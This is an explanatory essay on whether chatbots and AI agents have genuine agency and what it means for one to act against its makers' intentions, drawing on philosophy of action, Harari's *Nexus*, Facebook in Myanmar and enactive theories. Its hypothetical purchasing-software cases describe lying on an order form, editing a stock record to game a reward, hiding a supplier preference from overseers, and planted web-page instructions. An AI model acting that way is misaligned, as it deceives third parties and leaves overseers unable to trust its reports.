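# Whether AI systems have genuine agency, and what it means for a chatbot to act against its makers' intentions

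## What "agent" means, and how makers shape a chatbot

Agency is the capacity to act. A person exercises it by raising an arm, but not when someone else lifts the arm for them. Philosophers have mostly studied agency in humans and, less often, in other animals. Questions about agency now arise for software too, because companies sell chatbots and AI agents. A chatbot is a language model set up to answer messages in conversation. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools to carry out tasks with many steps. People say that both "decide", "refuse" or "go rogue". Critics answer that a program cannot act, so these words are at best figurative.

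The claim that a chatbot acted against its makers' intentions has two parts. One is that the chatbot acted, and the other is that its makers (the people and companies that train a system, write its standing instructions and release it) wanted something else. Either can be true without the other. A printer that jams does something its manufacturer didn't want, but no one thinks the printer acted. An employee who follows orders exactly is acting, though not against anyone's wishes.

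### Four uses of "agent"

In its loosest sense, "agent" means anything that brings about a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* opens with examples that range from a fire burning a log, through ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird, to a person knitting a sweater. Most philosophers of action focus on the last kind, the things that people do intentionally. Alvarez and Hyman (1998) dissent in *Agents and their actions*, holding that there are inanimate agents and that some human actions are not intentional under any description. But a sense of "agent" broad enough to include inanimate things does not settle any question specific to chatbots.

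Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that an action is intentional if a certain sense of "Why?" applies to it, the sense that asks for the person's reason. In her example, a man is asked why he is moving his arms up and down, and he answers that he is working a pump. Asked why again, he says he is sending water to a house, and then that the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside, which he thinks will bring world peace. The answers run from means to ends, and each gives a description under which he acts intentionally. If he replied that he had no idea he was pumping water, then he was not pumping it intentionally. A chatbot can also answer "Why?", but that alone shows little about whether it acts intentionally, because Anscombe's answers must give the order of means and ends in which the person really acted, and a fluent explanation after the fact may not.

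Donald Davidson gave the account of acting for a reason that most later philosophers either adopted or argued with. In a 1963 paper, he argued that a reason consists of a desire and a belief, which together make sense of the action from the agent's point of view and also cause it. His opponents denied that they cause it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Suppose Larry also wanted a bottle of cream soda and believed that Gus sold it. That reason would make just as much sense of the trip. If he in fact went for the haircut, something must distinguish the reason he acted on from the one he merely had. Davidson's answer is that only his reason for getting a haircut caused him to go.

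This yields what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory. An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. It is intentional under a description if a belief and a desire make sense of it under that description and cause it in the right way. For example, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, these are three descriptions of one action. The person didn't alert the burglar intentionally, but still did it, because the same action was intentional under the description "flipping the switch".

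The same reasoning bears on who did what when a chatbot misbehaves. For example, a company releases a chatbot on purpose, and the chatbot's reply insults a customer. If the chatbot is not an agent, the insult is another effect of the company's action, so the company insulted the customer without meaning to. But if the chatbot is an agent, the insult may be the chatbot's own act.

Davidson never managed to spell out what it means for a belief and a desire to cause an action "in the right way", and he doubted that anyone could. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire have caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not let go on purpose. Later philosophers proposed repairs, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia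 of Philosophy reviews. Some require the movement to stay sensitive to circumstances, so that the climber would release his hands differently if the rope turned out to be sticky. Harry Frankfurt required something that guides the movement while it happens, whereas Davidson had looked only at what sets it off. Michael Bratman treated intentions as distinct from beliefs and desires, since a person can want clean teeth, know that this takes a dentist, and still stay at home. Guidance is the hard requirement to establish for software, because engineers can often show that something inside a model caused an output, but it is much harder to show that it guided the output towards an aim.

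Davidson's definition requires an agent to have beliefs and desires, but not a biological body. Philosophers interpret this requirement in two ways. Daniel Dennett holds that it is right to attribute beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so predicts its behavior well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on this view, there is no obvious obstacle to machines being agents. Most defenders of the standard theory are realists, who require inner states that represent the world, and it is far from obvious that any AI system has them. Davidson himself thought that only creatures with language have beliefs. He considered language necessary for belief but not sufficient, so a chatbot's fluency would not be enough to make it an agent under his definition.

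Computer scientists use a much less demanding definition. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook, define an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Mathematically, its behaviour is a function f : P* → A, which assigns an action to every possible history of perceptions. One simple example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, then sucks up the dirt if there is any and otherwise moves to the other square. In *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides from the same book, Russell, Norvig and Roli list thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig offer the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. A pocket calculator that shows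 4 after someone enters 2 + 2 fits the definition, but they think calling it an agent would hardly help anyone understand it.

They also use "autonomy" in their own sense. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it perceives, so a vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt will appear has more autonomy than one that follows a fixed table. Philosophers often use the word in a stronger sense, in which an autonomous agent sets its own ends.

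The product sense is narrower than the textbook's. A company that advertises an AI agent means a language model with tools and memory that can search, fill in forms or run code until it has finished a task. There is no agreed point at which a chatbot with a few tools becomes an agent. In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. For example, a company's buyer who signs for a load of steel commits the company to pay for it. Economists borrowed both terms and emphasized that the agent has their own interests and knows things the principal does not, so the principal has to arrange pay and supervision to keep the agent acting in the principal's interests.

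Suppose an office employs a woman as a purchasing agent to buy its printer paper, then gives her job to a language model that can browse suppliers' sites and place orders. The woman was an agent in the philosopher's sense because she bought paper for reasons, and in the lawyer's sense because she could commit the office to a contract. Both she and the software meet the textbook's definition, but only the software is an AI agent in the product sense. Lawyers have generally reserved their sense for persons and attributed a program's orders to whoever uses it. The remaining question is whether the software buys paper for reasons, and neither the textbook's definition nor the product label helps answer it.

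People easily confuse these senses. The research consortium IVADO held a symposium on the problem in May 2026, and *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that the speakers disagreed widely. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre granted that AI agents interact with their surroundings and adapt to them, but argued that people assign their goals from outside, whereas an agent in the philosophical sense pursues its own ends. Anandi Hattiangadi denied that language models have beliefs, desires or intentions, describing them as statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text. Jeff Sebo objected to treating agency as a yes-or-no question. He distinguished minimal agency, which requires goal-directed and adaptive behavior, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency, which adds reflection on them. He also warned against holding machines to stricter standards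 than people, whose biology and upbringing shape them too. This warning weakens Cossette-Lefebvre's argument, because few human aims would count as a person's own if having an outside source disqualified them. It doesn't affect Hattiangadi's argument, because she denies that language models have aims at all.

From here on, "agent" alone has the philosopher's sense and "AI agent" the product sense.

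### How makers build a chatbot

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next piece (a word or part of a word). Makers start with random numbers and a vast collection of writing. At each point in the collection, a training program compares the model's probabilities with the actual next piece and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that piece more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all the pieces xₜ. Each term is close to zero when the model gave the actual next piece a probability close to 1, and grows as that probability falls.

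At this stage, the makers choose the text and the measure of success, but they don't write rules about what the model should say. The resulting model continues documents and does not yet reliably answer questions. Given an exam question, it may well produce another one.

Post-training gives the model the character and conduct that its makers have chosen. Commonly, people first write conversations in which the assistant replies as the makers would like, and the model trains on them by the same method of prediction as before. Next, the model produces several answers to one message, people mark the one they prefer, and a second network learns to predict these preferences as a score, which serves as a reward. The training program adjusts the model so that answers with high scores become more probable. For mathematics and programming, the makers can do without human judges and reward any correct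 answer or any program that passes its tests. In this part of the process, they grade only results and do not specify how the model should reach them, so an answer reached by a method they would have disliked earns the same reward unless they detect the method when grading.

Some makers also publish a specification, a document that sets out how the model should behave. They turn its written rules into example conversations and into guidance for the people or models that do the grading, rather than building them in the way the rules of addition are built into a calculator's circuits. The specification's influence on the model's habits depends on how well they do this.

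After training, the makers can still give the model instructions through a system prompt, a standing text that it receives before the user's message. For example, the prompt might include the name of the shop using the chatbot and a list of topics to avoid. The system prompt changes the probabilities of the text that follows it. Post-training has made the reply likely, but not certain, to follow the instructions. Software picks a piece of text at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the reply, and runs the model again for the next piece until the reply is complete.

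An AI agent needs one more part, an ordinary program around the model. The program adds a list of tools to the text, such as a web search or a payment form, along with the format for requesting them. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. A run is one such execution, including its record of text and actions. The makers can write strict rules into this program. If the code blocks every payment above $500, nothing the model writes will get a larger one through, unless the code has a flaw or there is another way to pay.

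### Four levels of makers' intentions

Because makers shape a chatbot in several places, the question of what they wanted can have several answers. Suppose that the software that buys the office's paper runs on one company's model, and that a second company wrote the system prompt. Both are makers. An observer could look for their intentions at four levels:

- Written instructions. The system prompt tells the software to buy the cheapest paper of the right size.
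- Published specification. The first company's document forbids lying to third parties.
- Training signal. In post-training, runs that ended with a confirmed order at a low price earned more reward.
- Unstated purpose. Everyone wants the office to have paper at a fair price and without embarrassment, and nobody thought of writing that down.

Suppose a supplier offers schools a discount, and its order form asks whether the buyer is a school. If the software falsely ticks the box, it satisfies the written instruction and does what the training signal favours, but it breaks the specification and defeats the unstated purpose. If it leaves the box empty, it pays more than it had to and departs from the literal wording of the instruction. A sensible employee would read "cheapest" as "cheapest that we can honestly get", using the unstated purpose to interpret the instruction.

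A claim that a system went against its makers' intentions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which level of intention. Most complaints concern the unstated purpose, which is also the level with the weakest evidence, since a company in trouble can always say afterwards that it never wanted this. Outsiders can read a system prompt if the company releases it. The training signal is an intention only in a limited sense, because it records what the makers chose to reward, which may be a poor match for anything they had in mind.

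### Five ways an output can depart from them

Outputs miss these levels for quite different reasons. The sorting into five kinds below is this reference's own, and the later cases test it.

The simplest case is plain error. The software misreads a product page and orders A3 paper instead of A4, which serves no one. Error is not evidence of agency, since thermostats also go wrong. It does not count against agency either, at least in people. On Davidson's view, a miscalculation is still an action because the person is calculating and means to get the sum right.

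A second possibility is that a user steers the software. For example, an employee falsely tells it that the director has approved a new coffee machine, and the software orders one. The employee's intention explains this output. Instructions hidden on a supplier's web page can have the same effect, because the model receives the page as text along with the rest of its input.

A chatbot may also depart from its instructions because they conflict or are unclear. If the system prompt contains instructions to buy the cheapest paper and also to buy recycled paper, and recycled paper costs more, any order breaks at least one instruction. Whoever wrote the prompt caused the problem. Conflicts between levels, like the one over the school discount, are also in this category.

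A gap between what the makers rewarded and what they wanted is harder to spot, because nothing has malfunctioned. Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a vacuum cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. It can get the best score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designer wanted a clean floor, and should have given a point for each clean square at each moment. Similarly, suppose the office software was trained with rewards for runs after which the stock record showed full shelves. The software may then edit the record. This matches what training rewarded but not the makers' unstated purpose, much as a salesman with a badly designed bonus may be paid for orders that customers later cancel.

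The remaining kind of departure comes from an aim of the system's own. Suppose the software keeps sending orders to one supplier even under quite different instructions, finds another route when someone blocks the first, and omits the supplier's name from reports to people who would object. If no error, user, muddled instruction or reward explains this, it is reasonable to say that the software has an aim. Only this kind of departure requires that the system be an agent. It is also what people usually fear when they say that a chatbot has turned on its makers, though they also assume that the system somehow registers what the makers want and pursues its aim anyway.

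An aim of this sort would most likely come from training. A badly chosen reward might explain how the software acquired its preference for the supplier, while the preference explains what it does now. The same output can then belong under both headings, so a record of the faulty reward would not prove that the aim is absent. It would help to test the software in a setting where favoring the supplier no longer earns the old reward.

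Persistence alone is weak evidence that a system has an aim. A system with an aim would change its method when the old one stopped working. Russell and Norvig describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will do so dozens of times. Software with a similar routine would keep sending orders to a supplier that had gone out of business.

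## The printing press and the chatbot: Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI is an agent, whereas every earlier invention was a tool. He writes that knives and bombs do not choose their victims, so people decided how to use them, but that AI can process information and make decisions in people's place. He adds that AI can produce new ideas, whereas gramophones played music without composing any and microscopes showed cells without designing drugs. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he makes the same contrast with Gutenberg's press, which could copy the Bible but not write a new commentary on it.

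Harari's wording has changed over time. Fortune (2023) reported a London talk in which he set AI apart from the printing press and nuclear weapons but still called it "the first tool in history" of its kind. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the new book, he described AI as an alien agent instead.

In January 2026, Harari repeated the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) has the transcript. He said a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to murder someone, and he compared AI to a knife that makes this choice on its own. He also said AI can learn and change by itself.

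Harari claims that AI learns and changes by itself, makes decisions by itself, and creates new ideas. A system could do any one of these things without the others, and it could arguably do all three without having any aims.

### From the press to the AI agent

Harari devotes a chapter of *Nexus* to how computers differ from printing presses. Several other technologies fall between the press and today's AI agents, and comparing them all makes the differences clearer.

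| Technology | Who selects the content | Who composes it | Who starts the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Publisher or printer | Author | Printer |
| Radio | Editors at the station | Writers, speakers and musicians | Broadcaster |
| Search engine | Ranking program, from pages that match a query | People who write the pages | User who types the query |
| Recommendation algorithm | Ranking program, mostly from posts the user did not ask for | Other users and publishers | User who opens the app, or the company, through notifications |
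| Chatbot | Language model | Language model | User who sends a message |
| AI agent | Language model, which also picks sources and tools | Language model | Person who assigns the task or sets a timer; the model then requests further steps |

Software began selecting information for people with the search engine, well before chatbots, and began composing it much later. Starting the process has shifted least from people to software. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps that nobody individually requested, but it normally begins because someone gave it a task.

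Whether software "makes decisions" depends on what counts as a decision. Harari's examples include computers that decide who gets a mortgage or a job. Suppose a bank adds up points for income and past debts, and refuses a mortgage to anyone with fewer than 50. If a program does the adding, the bank has still chosen the rule. But if the program learned its rule from thousands of old loans, nobody at the bank chose it, and perhaps nobody there can state it. Harari is right that this is an important change, because people have handed over the standard for judging cases as well as the cases themselves.

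That still falls short of agency in the philosophical sense. A landmine is a bomb whose victim no person picks, but that does not make the mine capable of choosing.

Harari's knife example covers several different cases. One motorized kitchen knife might jerk at random and sometimes stab the cook. A second might have a camera and stab anyone wearing red, because its manufacturer wrote that rule. A third might have learned from examples whom to stab, so nobody wrote its rule. In each case, the person in the kitchen does not decide whether the knife cuts salad or flesh, but nothing suggests that the knife wants anyone dead or has a reason for stabbing them. A fourth knife might go round to the window when its intended victim locks the door. Harari's description fits all four, but only the fourth gives much reason to think that it has an aim.

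The claim about new ideas is stronger as a description of what chatbots produce. A chatbot can write a commentary on a Bible passage that no one has written before. Novelty and surprise are weak tests on their own, since a kaleidoscope makes patterns that nobody designed and dice surprise people. But a reader can also follow the commentary's reasoning, check it against the passage and find it wrong. No press or radio set ever contributed anything like that of its own. Whether the chatbot meant what it wrote is a separate question. Someone who denies that language models have intentions, as Anandi Hattiangadi does, can accept everything Harari says about new text and medicines and still deny that any machine had an idea.

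### What "learns by itself" means after release

Training changes the numbers in a language model, called its weights. After the makers release the model, its weights usually stay the same, however many people use it. Timaite and Castelle write in *Agents without Agency* (2025) that present-day models have no facility for continual learning.

If a chatbot gives a traveler the wrong time for a train and she corrects it, its answers will probably reflect the correction for the rest of that conversation, because her message is now part of the text that the model receives. In a new conversation the next day, it may make the same mistake. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and add them to later ones, without changing the model. The makers may also train a new version on conversations like this one, but they decide whether to do so and what to reward.

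A chatbot therefore "learns by itself" in two limited ways. During training, it acquires habits that nobody specified, and during a conversation or a run, it can use information it has just received. A released model generally does not keep learning over the months in which people use it. Recommendation algorithms often do, because companies commonly retrain them on new clicks, yet few people regard a list of suggested videos as the work of an agent.

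However, a chatbot with fixed weights could still be an agent. A person with severe amnesia may form no lasting memories and still make tea because she is thirsty. Harari's claim about learning fits released chatbots the worst of his three claims, but it also matters least to his conclusion.

### Facebook's recommendations in Myanmar

Harari's most detailed example is a recommendation algorithm. In 2016, Facebook and Myanmar's state-owned telephone company arranged for people to use the site without it counting against their mobile data. According to American Scientist's *Technology has Social Consequences* (2018), the site's users in the country rose from 2 million in 2014 to 30 million in 2017. Hate speech and false stories about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, also spread on the site.

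People wrote this material. *Dangerous Speech, Anti-Muslim Violence, and Facebook in Myanmar* (Fink, 2018) describes how Buddhist ultranationalists used Facebook to stoke fear and make violence easier, and how the government's use of the site reinforced anti-Muslim rhetoric. The New York Times opinion article *Facebook Has Been a Disaster for the World* adds that the military used Facebook for years to incite genocidal violence, which led to mass death and displacement.

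Facebook later acknowledged that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. Harari objects that this puts most of the blame on users and leaves out what the company's algorithms did. In a passage from *Nexus* reproduced in The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, he compares the algorithms to newspaper editors rather than printing presses. One monk, Wirathu, posted hateful messages. Another, the abbot Vithuddha, sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims in his monastery and told a mob that it would have to kill him too. Harari calls the algorithms the "kingmakers" between such men. He writes that they could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes, but decided to spread conspiracy theories.

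Independent evidence supports the claim that the algorithms did more than pass messages along. According to the technology writer Ben Werdmuller, Amnesty International found that they "proactively amplified and promoted content" that incited hatred of the Rohingya, starting as early as 2012. Their share of the harm is harder to establish. Kissane reports in *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* that calls for violence also spread through officers' speeches, Buddhist temples and anonymous Bluetooth messages, none of which needed a ranking algorithm. Facebook stood out because it was on every phone, partly as a result of a deal people had negotiated over data charges.

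The editor comparison depends on what a ranking program does. In simplified form, the program takes each post that could appear in a user's feed, estimates how likely the user is to respond in various ways, and adds up the results:

score = w₁ · p(click) + w₂ · p(comment) + w₃ · p(share)

The program learns the probabilities from users' past behavior. The company's engineers choose the numbers w₁, w₂ and w₃, which set how much each response counts. The highest-scoring posts go to the top. Suppose an angry post has a 10 percent chance of drawing a comment and a sermon has a 2 percent chance. If the two are otherwise equal, the angry post will come first. As Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* explains, companies build such systems to promote engagement because it brings in advertising revenue.

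Harari is right that Facebook's program, unlike a printing press, selects what to show. Nobody at Facebook had to pick out Wirathu's posts for each reader. But a newspaper editor can read both monks, see that one of them may get people killed, and leave him out even though covering him would sell papers. The formula above has no term for that danger. The program "could have" recommended cooking classes in the sense that such posts were available and people at Facebook could have chosen settings that favored them.

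The recommendations fit the training signal, which rewarded engagement. They conflicted with the purpose Facebook later professed, although a critic could reply that engagement was also the company's purpose and only the consequences were unwelcome. Either way, the gap between what the makers rewarded and what they wanted, or say they wanted, can explain the recommendations without assuming that the algorithm had an aim.

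Facebook's *You and the Algorithm* (2021) calls for companies to be frank about how their algorithms work and to give users more control. A version published by SmartCompany describes ranking as "a dynamic partnership between people and algorithms" and rejects a comparison between Facebook's users and the hero of *The Truman Show*, who has no control over his world. This is a poor defense in Myanmar's case, because the Rohingya families who fled had no say in what appeared in their neighbors' feeds. It also leaves out the company itself. Harari and Facebook disagree about who is to blame, but both assign the algorithm a role that belongs at least partly to the people who set its goals.

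At Davos, Harari compared AI to mercenaries. In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he retells the story of a British king who hires Anglo-Saxons to fight his enemies. They win, notice that the country is rich and its people weak, and take it for themselves. Harari says leaders understand that a mercenary has a mind of his own, but do not expect AI to take power from them. He concludes that "if they can think, they are agents". Earlier in the session, he asked leaders whether their countries would recognize AI systems as legal persons.

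The mercenaries are clearly agents, because they want land and change sides to get it. Facebook's algorithm did neither, but kept producing what the company had rewarded. The two examples therefore call for different remedies. Changing the reward might have fixed the feed, but raising the mercenaries' pay would not have been enough if they wanted the country.

Harari's evidence that AI can think is also limited. To people who call it "glorified autocomplete", he answers that humans do not know where their own next word comes from either. This is a fair warning against trusting introspection. But two processes that we cannot observe may still work quite differently, and the comparison does not show that a language model wants anything. Harari himself says there is no evidence that AI systems feel anything.

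### Agency as impact

Some sociologists and philosophers of technology think the inside of the machine is the wrong place to look for agency. On one version of their view, agency is the difference a thing makes within human practices. Timaite and Castelle trace this idea to the sociologist Bruno Latour, who complained that if only intentional human conduct counts as action, it is hard to see how a hammer, a basket or a door closer could act.

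This view explains things that a list of the machine's abilities would miss. Two loan officers, for example, might use the same scoring program. One looks at the score and then makes up her own mind, while the other has forty applications to finish before lunch and always follows it. The program has far more influence in the second office, and the officer there has less than his job title suggests. A rule that "a human makes the final decision" would describe both offices but protect applicants only in the first.

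If impact makes something an agent, then the printing press was an agent, and so, probably, was *The Hammer of Witches*, a manual from 1486 that was printed on it. Harari himself stresses how much the press changed. According to *Information has no essential link to truth* (Wink, 2025), a summary of his *Nexus*, the press contributed to both the Scientific Revolution and an explosion of witch hunts, and *The Hammer of Witches* far outsold Copernicus.

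A defender can reply that things have impact in different ways. A press copies, a ranking program evaluates, and a commander sets goals, so we can call them all agents and still tell them apart. This restores most of the distinctions in the table above, but not the one that matters when people accuse a chatbot of defying its makers. If acting only means making a difference, then acting against the makers' intentions only means having an effect they did not want, as a jammed printer does.

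Using the word "agency" broadly can also make people seem less responsible than they are. Timaite and Castelle cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned in 1994 that attributing agency to nonhuman things may deflect attention from human power and accountability.

### Agency as something people ascribe

Timaite and Castelle prefer to treat agency as a status that people give to one another and sometimes to machines. They want researchers to study when people treat an AI system as an agent and hold it to account, instead of measuring how much agency it contains. Whether a system counts as an agent can then vary from one observer to the next. In a 2024 study they cite, some people described a chatbot as an agent after talking with it, and others did not.

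Timaite and Castelle borrow two dimensions of agency from linguistic anthropology. Flexibility covers controlling one's behavior, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means that other people praise or blame an agent, recognize its right to do certain things, and expect it to meet obligations. They compared six definitions from AI research in the 1990s, including Russell and Norvig's, and found that only one allowed for any part of accountability.

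They then ask whether users treat today's AI agents this way. Blaming one for a failure seems pointless if it cannot learn from the blame. It can readily generate an explanation of what it did, but the explanation may have little to do with how it produced the earlier output. They also ask whether anyone would give an AI agent a gift and expect one in return. They argue that if these questions sound absurd, people do not yet attribute much agency to such systems, whatever companies call them.

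This account explains well why the label matters to companies. If a firm can persuade the public that its software acted on its own, some of the blame may shift to the software. Timaite and Castelle call this way of avoiding liability "agency washing", and the word "rogue" raises the same question of blame in the disputes of 2026. Harari wanted to take away Facebook's excuse that its users were at fault, but saying that the algorithms decided could give the company another excuse.

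Timaite and Castelle also object to experiments in which researchers tell a language model to pursue a goal that requires deception and then report that it deceived someone. They argue that the researchers had already assumed that the model could follow an obligation and anticipate other people's reactions. Someone who thinks that agency is a real capacity should take that objection seriously too, because a test that assumes the capacity cannot show that it exists.

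Defining agency by ascription has a serious difficulty. If a town put the press that printed *The Hammer of Witches* on trial, and everyone took part in earnest, the press would be an agent for that town. It would be hard to say what the townspeople had got wrong. The definition also makes the opposite and worse mistake of denying agency to people whom nobody treats as agents. A woman alone on an island, whom everyone believes dead, still mends her net because she wants fish. Slaves still acted for reasons when their society refused to treat them as answerable persons.

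Timaite and Castelle could answer that people do not ascribe agency arbitrarily, and that a real community would soon give up blaming a press. That is plausible, but presumably because a press shows none of the flexibility on their own list. It does not adjust its behavior to achieve anything, and it prints a sermon or a witch-hunting manual equally well. We have to look at what each machine can do to explain why people hesitate over a chatbot and not over a press.

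## A bacterium, a thermostat and a language model: the minimal conditions for agency

A bacterium has no brain or language, and nobody holds it responsible for what it does. It cannot act by Davidson's definition, because it has no beliefs. But some philosophers and cognitive scientists regard a bacterium swimming toward sugar as the simplest clear case of agency, because it keeps itself alive. If they are right, agency does not require beliefs, and a chatbot can be fluent without being an agent.

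Much of this debate starts from a definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in *Defining Agency* (2009). They complain that most definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, use words such as "perceive", "act" and "goal" without explaining them. They start from what these definitions share, which is that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in some environment. They draw three conditions from this and argue that anything that meets all three is an agent.

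### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. An observer can group any objects together, such as a table, a lamp and a computer as a "workplace", but only the observer's interest unites them. Barandiaran and colleagues think an agent cannot depend on an observer in this way. If every individual needed an observer to single it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end.

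A bacterium avoids this regress. Its chemical reactions produce the molecules that carry out those reactions and the membrane that holds the molecules together. A thermostat's case comes from a factory, and what counts as part of the thermostat depends on what we want to explain. We might include only the sensor and the switch, or also the wiring and the boiler.

The next condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues reject defining this by whose energy drives the movement, because a gliding bird spends very little of its own energy and still steers. They also reject relying on statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in the environment, because a person who dives off a cliff moves in almost the same way as one who falls, apart from a split second at the start.

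They ask instead whether the system changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third is asymmetrical because the system's own state changes some of those conditions, p, for a period T. The diver's muscles take her from standing on rock to falling through air. After that, gravity causes most of her movement, but the dive is still her action.

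The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. When its receptors detect that sugar has been increasing over the last few seconds, it tumbles less often, so on average it moves toward the sugar. This changes what it will encounter next, which is one condition for agency. A thermostat also does fairly well on this condition alone, because it turns on the boiler when the room gets cold and so changes how heat enters the room.

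Normativity, the last condition, requires a standard by which the system's behavior can succeed or fail. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease start in the person's own body, but they are not actions, because no goal or norm of that person governs them. A planet's motion doesn't meet the condition either, because a planet cannot fail to obey the laws of gravity. We can say that a thermostat has failed if the room is at 14 degrees when the resident wanted 20, but that standard is the resident's, and the cold makes no difference to the thermostat.

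Barandiaran and colleagues derive an agent's norms from self-maintenance. A bacterium's parts constantly decay, so it has to take in energy and material to keep existing. This makes sugar good for it and poison bad for it, regardless of what an observer thinks. Their full definition of an agent is a self-maintaining organization that regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so.

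Their table of examples specifies a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. The qualification matters because some bacteria swim toward chemicals they can sense but not digest. Such a bacterium has arguably made a mistake by its own standard, since it needed food and found none. But if its receptors work the same way whether or not it gets fed, it swims as it does because those receptors helped its ancestors survive, not because of its present state.

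A candle flame helps to keep itself going by melting the wax that feeds it and drawing in the air it needs, yet hardly anyone thinks that a flame ought to do anything. Barandiaran and colleagues can exclude the flame as an agent because it fails their condition of interactional asymmetry: it has no mechanism for changing its exchanges with its surroundings when the wax runs low. But this doesn't explain why self-maintenance should create an "ought" for the bacterium and not for the flame.

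The theory also has trouble with people, who often act against their own survival. A hunger striker acts for reasons, even though he damages his body. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, answer that norms can also arise from a person's habits, which form a network that sustains itself as the person exercises it. A philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right, for example, is maintaining herself as a philosopher. The theory can then count the hunger striker as an agent. It also no longer requires an agent's norms to come from its metabolism, which leaves open whether software could have a self-sustaining network of habits.

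### What a language model lacks

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models in the same paper, which they have revised since 2024. They conclude that a language model has neither individuality nor norms of its own and only partly meets the asymmetry condition.

A language model does not make or repair itself. People write the training program, supply the text and keep the servers running. After training, running the model does not change its weights. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say what the individual would be. The text passes through a fixed series of mathematical operations, and the hardware works in the same way whatever it is computing. A bacterium would soon fall apart if it stopped maintaining itself, whereas a model's weights can sit unused on a disk for years.

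The model also has nothing at stake when it produces an answer. Engineers chose the measure of error used in training, and a wrong answer does not endanger the model. Barandiaran and Almendros call its output "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and "purpose-bounded", because post-training keeps the output within limits that people accept. A chatbot's cake recipe puts the steps in an order that will produce a cake, but in their view the chatbot does not care whether anyone ends up with one.

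As evidence, they note that a model can often identify an error in its own output when asked, but does not do so unprompted. This evidence has become weaker, because models trained to write out their reasoning often correct an earlier step before anyone has replied.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behavior from whether the criteria come from the system. They answer no to both for language models, which they say learn by imitating human text and depend on outside signals for evaluation. Language models' ability to correct themselves casts doubt on the first answer. It doesn't affect the second, because people decided which answers training would reward. A thermostat likewise compares the room's temperature with a setting that someone else chose. A bacterium didn't choose its standards either, but it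 will die if it fails to meet them.

Barandiaran and Almendros give a mixed verdict on whether language models have interactional asymmetry. A language model does nothing until it receives text, and its calculation then follows a fixed path to a set of probabilities, which they compare to rolling downhill. But each piece of text the model adds becomes part of its next input, so the model partly reshapes the slope it is rolling down.

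They suggest that a language model, if it is not an agent, is an "interlocutor automaton". An automaton operates without anyone stepping in, but it does not define its own identity or norms. The model is an "interlocutor" both because it takes part in conversations and because it stands between its users and the vast amount of human writing it was trained on. They also call it a "library-that-talks".

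Barandiaran and Almendros think that users fill in part of a chatbot's side of the conversation, similar to how people can imagine a conversation with an absent friend by filling in the friend's side, except that the chatbot's replies do appear on the screen. They also reject the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which they think ignores how much these systems can do. The description also misrepresents parrots, which are agents.

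Suppose a company engineers a bacterium to swim toward spilled oil and digest it, but the bacterium swims toward sugar from a nearby drain instead. On this account, it has acted on its own norms and against its makers' intentions. A chatbot that insults a customer has no norms of its own to act on, so the insult must come from an error, a user, its instructions or its training. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that this lack of norms may be a safety feature, because a system that could create its own norms would be "open to revolt".

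The bacterium also shows that something with this kind of agency can act against a company's wishes without representing the company, the oil or the wishes.

### Adding tools, memory and a loop

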